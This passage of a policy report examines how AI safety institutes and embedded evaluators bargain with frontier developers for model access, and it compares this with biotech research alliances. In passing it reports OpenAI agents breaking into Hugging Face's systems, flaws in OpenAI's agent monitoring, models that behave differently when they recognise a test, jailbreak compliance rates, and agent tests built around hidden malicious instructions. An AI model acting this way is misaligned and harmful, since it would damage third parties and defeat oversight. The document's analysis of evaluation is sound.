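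OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. Both the company and the institute wanted them fixed, since security flaws hurt OpenAI's customers and take little work to fix. The case is weak evidence of what would happen if the only remedy were to postpone a launch by three months.

### Refused access and unwelcome findings

The British institute initially had little access to unreleased models. In April 2024, five months after the summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute access to models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The institute could not study these models without the developers' cooperation, because only the developers had them.

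Anthropic gave the institute a new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release that June. The press coverage and practical progress on sharing models securely may both have helped. The developers had never signed a binding promise, so the delay doesn't count as a loss of control by the institute. But it does show that a promise made at a summit meant little while developers could ignore it with almost no consequences.

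Institutes have also persuaded developers to make substantial changes. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that it had restructured its safeguards after attacks devised by the American and British institutes exposed a weakness in them. The restructuring is stronger evidence of influence than a quick software fix would be, because it required more engineering work. But the account comes from Anthropic, and developers have more reason to publicise advice they took than advice they rejected.

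That same month, CAISI published a much harsher assessment of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them and couldn't lose access by offending it. This fits the idea that institutes are more cautious when they depend on a company for access. However, the American government also wanted customers to choose American AI, so politics could explain the harsh tone equally well.

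The British institute had more at stake when it tested Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The quick publication suggests the institute had some freedom. But a finding that a model is good at hacking also advertises the model's ability, so it is easier to publish than a finding that the developer's safeguards don't work.

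The American government has stronger means of control than testing agreements. In June 2026 it lifted a block on Anthropic's Mythos and allowed companies and agencies to use the model, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that it had appropriate safeguards (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). CAISI had not announced any such power in its agreements, so the block presumably rested on other legal authority or on political pressure. The commerce secretary's ability to stop a release could make developers take the department's testers more seriously, even if no tester had asked for the block.

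A developer that left its voluntary testing agreement would lose some free expertise and goodwill, and might provoke the compulsory testing that such agreements help to avoid. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews in May 2026. Anthropic kept its agreement with CAISI even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk and the two sides were in court. If developers left, the institutes could still buy access to released models and download open ones, but they couldn't warn anyone about a dangerous model before its launch.

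### The American institute and its own government

CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan, which puts CAISI in charge of assessments related to national security. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* also describes the changes as a way to fit the administration's priorities. The government therefore had enough influence to reopen agreements with two companies much richer than CAISI. Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's main work, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, stayed largely the same, so the developers may have conceded little.

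The institute soon became unstable. In April 2026 the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his shares in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements. Within six days the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Fall resigned after a few months in the job.

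By November the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still lacked a permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

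The newer American testing scheme is also secretive. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't published it. The administration later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, even though it had settled a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Developers are unsure what they would gain by volunteering their models, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*.

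CAISI seems to have lost much of its independence to the government it belongs to, which can dismiss its director and has never given it a permanent legal basis. None of the events described above required a developer to outbargain the institute. The stronger partner doesn't necessarily want a weak institute. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer might want a capable federal tester out of concern for safety, or because it prefers one friendly national body to fifty states with their own rules.

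### What Britain and the companies contribute

News Times puts the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million, and the increase announced in October 2026 equals nearly two years of the institute's current budget. The increase was part of a package worth around £600 million, or $800 million. Anthropic's operating expenses the year before were more than fifteen times that amount, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Public money lets the institute hire its own staff and choose its own research questions, but it doesn't give the institute a right of access to a company's next model.

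The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development. OpenAI is offering £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the government's description. Both companies also promise access to advanced models, and Anthropic will provide technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will collaborate on research.

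At face value, the two companies therefore account for up to two thirds of the lab's £300 million launch funding. If running the models costs 40 percent of the list price, for example, £200 million of credits would cost the companies £80 million. The lab could also face a hold-up problem when the credits run out if its researchers have built their tools around one company's models. Having two main suppliers should help if researchers can move their work between them.

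The lab will formally be an independent non-profit, with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities, though the government has yet to name the members. No supplier has an announced seat or veto. The greater risk may be indirect. The government accepts credits from the same companies it needs AISI to criticise, so ministers might hesitate to back the institute in a dispute if the lab could lose its models as a result.

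Britain had mixed these interests before. In February 2025 the government changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute and set up a team on criminal misuse. The same government announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also reported an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the biosecurity lab on Anthropic's behalf, had previously been the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026). These connections give ministers reasons to avoid a quarrel with the company, though they don't prove that anyone has influenced a test.

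The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, depends less on any one company. It began in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million each, and Amazon's cloud division offered up to £5 million in computing credits. OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026, bringing the fund to about £27 million, and AISI announced 60 grants. If OpenAI withdrew, the fund would lose about a fifth of its money, but its researchers could still use the rest to study any model.

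The institute selects the projects with help from outside experts. OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence the process and would pay for more projects that had already passed review. Giving money after the reviewers have ranked the applications is a sensible but incomplete safeguard. The donor can't easily steer the choice, but Zico Kolter, who has chaired OpenAI's safety committee, is one of the project's advisers, and applicants who hope for future support may avoid topics they expect a donor to dislike.

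### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model shortly before release can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as a reason to place outside evaluators inside developers. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the model's safety depends partly on how well staff monitor it and respond to warning signs. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo sells its services to developers and wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but an incident in July 2026 supports its argument. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no test of a finished product could have caught this in time.

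In September Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators and give them employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies then negotiated the details with evaluators. Both had sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six people from the non-profit METR had offices, company computers and access to internal systems.

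Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague who works on risk, but customer data, legal advice and the design of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners in the largest banks. Banks, however, can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

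Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs the company's approval before publishing. Evaluators in an intermediate tier get more information and can publish without approval. Because Anthropic decides who moves up, an evaluator hoping for better access has a reason to be tactful.

OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out their terms at length. In an earlier pilot in July and August, OpenAI gave researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, deep access to its code and documents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found flaws in the system OpenAI uses to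 monitor its agents. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | One researcher each, escorted, using computers that stayed on site | Full 61-page report for OpenAI, broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not reveal what it removed |
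| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models, tests and safety documents | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's new work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work looks more like contract research than oversight, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

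The most important limits are on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm. If the files Apollo can see contain no record of the alarm, OpenAI can keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then state only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

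Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no agreed standards for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. The published terms support his account, though he may have a grievance.

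The evaluators lost little control, since Altman's promise had never given them a right. But OpenAI narrowed a public commitment within two months and still attracted respected partners. METR's better terms at Anthropic gave it little leverage over OpenAI. It could work with both companies, so refusing OpenAI's offer would have served only as a protest.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the access that developers have promised produces useful results. An evaluator could be given access in good faith and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe.

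Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits, in the investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators acknowledged these problems.) More people, more time and better methods would have helped them much more than further access.

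An evaluation covers only what the evaluator examines, however good its methods are. If OpenAI gives METR one training run to study, METR can reach sound conclusions about that run, but readers may mistake them for a judgment of the whole company. thezvi notes that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Developers also help decide what counts as a good test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies selling AI are among the main designers and promoters of evaluations, which they use in marketing and in debates over regulation.

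Anthropic's conditions for a good evaluator include some that a company can't meet just by giving an outsider access. The evaluator also needs the skill to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to behave well, and financial and operational independence from the developer.

### Who should pay for testing

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees may be reluctant to risk losing a client. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a solution in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists. Participating developers would pay fees into a common fund, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. A developer would still pay for its audit, but it couldn't choose a lenient auditor or drop one that had criticised it.

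The fees could be small. If Anthropic paid 0.1 percent of its computing spending, a figure the proposal doesn't specify, it would contribute about $18 million a year, based on its spending in the first half of 2026. That is nearly twice the American institute's budget. The fund could also pay new auditors while they built up expertise, so that developers and the public had more than a handful of auditors to rely on.

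A developer with something to hide could stay out of the clearinghouse, as it could with the planned standards authority. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and CAISI's recent history shows how quickly an administration can change one. Garcia and Siegel Singh recognise this danger. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the testing.

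Independent funding only partly protects a testing institute from developers' control. Taxpayers fund AISI, so developers can't cut its budget, but they can still decide what it can access.

### Powers to demand access

The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

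Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue would risk €1.5 billion, roughly twenty times AISI's yearly budget. In Nash's terms, the law makes a developer's fallback worse, so the Commission could get better cooperation without imposing a fine.

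American law offers much less. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't give the state a right to test their models. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's powers either, but a credible threat to legislate could strengthen AISI's position in the same way.

Voluntary agreements still have some advantages. The EU's rules mainly concern models that developers place on the European market, so it is less clear how far the Commission could insist on seeing a model that a company uses only internally. Formal demands also take time, and lawyers may dispute each one. A willing developer can send CAISI a model without safeguards weeks before launch and have its engineers explain how it works, whereas a reluctant one might supply only what the law requires and give the testers no help in understanding the model.

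The EU's powers would therefore be most useful against a developer that refused all testing. They would help less in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the company has given the evaluators access and the disagreement is over whom they can talk to.

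## The international network of AI safety institutes

The British and American institutes also belong to a network of public bodies that compare methods and test models together. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced plans for it at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November that year, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

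The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the network as a forum for technical experts. Its members planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries at every level of development take part. Each of the four plans is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement contains no voting rule, shared budget or binding duty, so every member pays for its own work. Members can decline any project without needing a veto, but they can't compel each other to act.

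The members' resources differ widely. Britain's institute has several times the budget of its American counterpart. Canada launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of Britain's annual budget. But budget is a poor predictor of access to models, because the leading developers are subject to American law and the EU can demand access to models on its market. Britain was the only member outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in spring 2026.

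### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. Each lead institute ran models itself, while most other members translated material, checked results or ran smaller experiments.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | United States, UK, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity |
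| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) | One closed and one open model, both unnamed, in the tests of leaks and fraud | AI agents, in nine languages for leaks and fraud |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute contributed to the three exercises. It reports that in the pilot, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

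The February 2025 exercise tested safeguards in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu to see whether those that work in English also work in the other languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, including jailbreaks and questions about crime, privacy and intellectual property. Singapore ran them on the two models. A third model then judged the answers, and speakers of each language checked its judgments.

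On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. The judging model was less dependable, and its ratings differed from those of human reviewers on about 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. It often wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, it accepted a reply explaining how to run a DNA test on a named person's hair because the reply included some legal cautions.

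In July 2025 the institutes moved on to agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were harmful requests, and others were innocent requests that required the agent to read a file or website containing a hidden malicious instruction. The tools were simulated, so no one was harmed when a fraud succeeded.

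The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. These figures measure competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or misusing a tool. In English, about 30 percent of attempts at innocent tasks failed in execution. Human reviewers disagreed with the two judging models on 15 to 41 percent of the results, depending on the judge and the language, so an institute that relied on automatic scoring alone could have reached quite different conclusions.

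Neither the pilot nor the language tests needed a developer's permission, because anyone could download the models. This helps explain how Singapore, which has no frontier developer, led so much of the work. It had staff, testing software called Moonshot and a practical interest in the subject, since it has four official languages. Singapore would have been in a much weaker position in an exercise on unreleased American models.

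### Who shaped the method

Singapore plainly did more than take part. It wrote the guides that told reviewers how to score answers, built the calculator that turned their scores into results, and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues count how often the published reports show each member leading an exercise, running models, or adding to the design with new tasks, tools or measures:

| Member | Shaped the design | Ran models | Led |
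|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Singapore and the United Kingdom have a recorded role in all three exercises, and each of the other members has a recorded role in two. These counts come from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members.

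Kenya's role grew between the two 2025 exercises. In the first, it reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In the second, which tested agents, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools they required. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework. Adan and colleagues class this as "extractive collaboration", in which one party contributes labour, data or limited design work to a project that others control.

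That label is a little harsh. The reports name Kenyan staff as authors, and there is no record of Canada, a far richer country, running models either. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to. But the study is right that Kenya had little say over how the tests worked. It had a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated compute on the public record, so it might have struggled to repeat the tests alone. The judging models were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers could correct the Kiswahili scores, but the judge and its instructions came from someone else's framework. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, isn't a member of the network.

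Members without a leading role could still influence later tests by raising objections. After the language exercise, reviewers objected to seeing the judging model's verdict beside the answer they were assessing, and Singapore separated the two for the agent tests. Canada pointed out that some prompts made no sense under its law, including one that treated copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright, although the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Canada urged the network to account for regional differences in future. The agent exercise culturally adapted some tasks, but not all.

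France and South Korea also ran their own experiments. France varied the judge's instructions, and South Korea tested models of various sizes. Seah and colleagues report what the network learned about method from these experiments but leave them out of the main safety findings.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This seems a sensible remedy for Kenya, and an inexpensive one while the tests use open models. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the network to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, so that a wider group of countries helps decide what to measure. This would help countries outside the network, though it wouldn't give them more compute.

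The United States, meanwhile, was doing less. It helped lead the pilot, contributed only comments on the cybersecurity analysis in February 2025, and took no part in the agent exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it as a participant in the February exercise. Membership had required little of the United States, and it lost little by staying away. The richest member therefore didn't dominate the joint tests. Britain and Singapore ran them because they were willing to do the work, which fits Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction that whoever values a shared good most will provide most of it.

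### Why the network dropped "safety" from its name

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which the trade publication MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

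The obvious explanation is that the United States had reset the agenda. The Trump administration had renamed its own institute in June 2025, replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation". In 2026 it also renamed a consortium of companies and universities that advises on AI measurement, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The other members had good reason to go along, because a network for testing advanced AI would be much less useful without the country where most of that AI comes from. The United States would lose much less by leaving.

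But Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in February 2025, months before the Americans did. This could show that the two governments wanted the same thing, or that Britain anticipated the American change. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*, a Spanish-language report from that month, supports the second reading. It describes the change as part of an effort to get closer to Trump, and reports that some people hoped agreement on AI would spare Britain in his trade war. The site is not a strong source, but the timing is suggestive, because Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a declaration on AI at the Paris summit that same week.

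The joint tests are better evidence that the members agreed. All three took place before the network changed its name. In both 2025 exercises, the institutes mainly aimed to improve their methods and treated the models' results as secondary, so "measurement, evaluation and science" describes what they were already doing. They also kept some of their earlier concerns. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists attention to different languages and cultures among the points on which members agree.

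The same list suggests that the emphasis did shift. In 2024 the members set out to understand the risks of advanced AI and reduce harm. By 2026 they considered it an open question whether evaluators should use risk models, which describe how the ability being measured could lead to real-world harm. The institutes in Singapore and Canada still have "safety" in their names, so the word can't have been a problem for every member.

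American policy probably determined the new name and its timing, but the technical programme would have been much the same without it. There is no public record of a vote or an objection, so outsiders can't distinguish members that welcomed the change from any that disliked it but kept quiet to keep the Americans in. The United States did stay, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the February list on an American government website.

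### American control over British access

A later dispute shows American power more clearly. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic had not given the institute its latest version of Mythos or explained why, according to a later Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes the instruction as a request. Either way, the British institute's large budget and agreements with the developers didn't protect its access.

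The United States and Britain had once planned to cooperate much more closely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, and that the American institute intended to work with the British one when giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. The network's mission statement did not oblige the United States to continue cooperating in this way. Britain coordinated the network but took its complaint directly to Washington.

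The United States reversed its position in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring about the conversations that led to it. Asked whether the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain's restored access depended on American consent, and the other members, which had less access to begin with, could expect no better treatment.

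### The 2026 best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The document is for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models for businesses or governments. Its instructions are recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them, and it doesn't require members to test a model, share a result or give one another access.

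The document advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they start, and to keep full records of what a model was asked and how it replied. If they adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model, they should use one set of questions for this and report results from another. As a starting point, the document suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final test. It also recommends checking automatic judges against human ones, a step the joint tests had shown to be necessary.

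The guidance covers only existing tests that a computer can score, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether it helps people do harm, most of the special problems of testing agents, and how to interpret results. It therefore omits much of what a government would need to know before deciding whether a model was safe, though members may return to these topics. They plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

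The United States influenced this document even though it was absent from the agent exercise. The network built the guidance mainly on a draft by NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, and refers readers to that draft throughout. The guidance also draws heavily on British and Singaporean work, including the two countries' testing software. Singapore, Canada and France, but not Kenya, wrote companion papers on questions the network had left open. Singapore's covers testing whole AI systems, Canada's covers what evaluators should publish, and France's covers what to do first when time and money are short.

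Voluntary guidance can still become binding in effect if a government requires its contractors to follow it, or if a court uses it to judge whether an evaluator was careful. The EU is the member most likely to take a step like this, because its code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. In that case, the members that wrote the technical advice would have helped write a rule, and evaluators in Nairobi and Ottawa might have to follow it to work for European clients.

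## Control rights in biotechnology research alliances

Most AI safety ventures are only a few years old, and outsiders rarely see the full agreements. Contracts between biotechnology companies and drug manufacturers provide much more evidence on whether poorer partners give up control. Small companies with rare scientific knowledge have been partnering with large companies that have capital since the 1970s, and economists have read hundreds of their contracts clause by clause.

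*Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) describes a typical alliance, in which the drug company provides the money and the biotechnology company does most of the research. They develop the drug together, and the drug company usually sells it. The biotechnology company owns the patents but has to license the relevant ones to its partner, which keeps most of the profit and pays a royalty. Many biotechnology companies compete for a small number of funders, so they usually need a deal more than the funders do.

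### How many rights the research companies gave up

*The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) examined 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995 and counted how many of 25 control rights each one gave to the company paying for the research. These included the rights to manage clinical trials, manufacture the drug, control patent lawsuits and shelve a project. The study left out rights that appeared in fewer than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of the contracts.

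The funder could also delay the researchers' publications in 33 percent of the alliances in which it could shelve a project, and suppress them altogether in 17 percent. AI evaluators now negotiate over both rights.

Lerner and Merges then compared the number of rights the funder received with the finances of both companies. In the table below, a negative correlation means the funder tended to get fewer rights when the figure in the first column was higher. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship.

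| Measure | Correlation with the funder's rights | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Research company's cash | −0.21 | below 0.01 |
| Research company's total assets | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| Research company's research spending | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| Research company's revenue | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Funder's cash | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Funder's total assets | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Money all biotechnology companies raised from share sales in the previous quarter | −0.03 | 0.67 |

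Research companies with more money kept more control. Funders with more cash also got more rights, but their assets, revenue and research spending made no clear difference. A small research company's bargaining position therefore seems to have depended more on its own finances than on the funder's size.

The effect was modest, however. In regressions that also accounted for patents and stock market conditions, a research company with $100 million more in shareholders' equity (assets minus debts) gave up about 1.1 fewer rights, and one with $100 million more in total assets gave up about 0.8 fewer. Few biotechnology companies were anywhere near that rich. A company with almost no assets would have given up nine or ten rights. Repligen, which Lerner and Merges studied closely, had $41 million in assets, considerably more than average, and this would have reduced that number by about a third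 of one right.

The relationship held when Lerner and Merges controlled for the year of signing and when they dropped four rights that often appeared alongside others. But their regressions explained at most 10 percent of the variation in the number of rights, so most of the differences between contracts had other causes.

The link between money and control fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that research partners short of cash will lack control. Another result fits their model less well: funders got more rights over early-stage projects than over later ones. The model predicts that researchers should get more control over early projects, because a contract can specify very little about them and their success depends heavily on the researchers' own efforts. Lerner and Merges suspected that companies with early projects might simply have been poorer.

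Research companies with little money gave up more rights if they had more relevant patents, while richer companies with more patents gave up fewer. Perhaps funders wanted more from poor companies with valuable patents, and those companies could not refuse. Lerner and Merges thought this result cast doubt on whether the partners were dividing control to get the most value from the project.

### Three negotiations

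The Californian company ALZA was close to collapse when it signed an alliance with the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy in January 1978. It had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. It had also broken the terms of its loans and couldn't sell shares to the public. Ciba-Geigy got eight of ALZA's eleven board seats, 80 percent of the shareholder votes, a large majority on the committee that approved research projects, and the power to block alliances with anyone else.

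Even this didn't give Ciba-Geigy control of the research. Ciba-Geigy was the richer partner and could outvote ALZA's managers, but it depended on ALZA's scientists to do the work, and they went around its middle managers or ignored their instructions. Lerner and Malmendier report that the companies also clashed over the scientists' publications and their work with third parties. In November 1981, Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back to ALZA.

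Most of Ciba-Geigy's votes came with its shares, but a company could obtain a veto like Ciba-Geigy's over other alliances by contract alone. *Control Capture and Competition* (2026), an American law essay, argues that contracts can give one company effective control of another without buying shares, and that competition authorities should review such contracts as they would a merger.

ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position. In March 1991 it was considering an alliance but feared that a drug company would drag out the talks until it had almost run out of money. It sold shares to the public in May, which, in Rubinstein's terms, made delay less harmful to it before it started bargaining. In December it announced an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow, keeping an equal role in planning how to market the drugs in the United States.

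Repligen's 1992 alliance with Eli Lilly, to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, shows partners trading control for money. The companies negotiated at length over clinical trials, marketing and manufacturing. Lilly knew far more about marketing and got control of it, while Repligen kept much of the control over developing its main drug candidate. Repligen also won the right to manufacture the drug unless it ran into serious trouble with regulators. In return, it accepted a royalty of 5 percent of the sales price, lower than the companies had first planned, although Lilly agreed to buy the drug at a price above Repligen's expected costs.

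None of these rights could prevent Lilly from leaving. The drug candidate reached human trials within thirteen months, and in June 1995 the companies extended the project. Lilly pulled out three months later, citing a change in its priorities. Repligen lost the partner that paid for the work, while Lilly still had many other projects.

### Alliances signed when money was scarce

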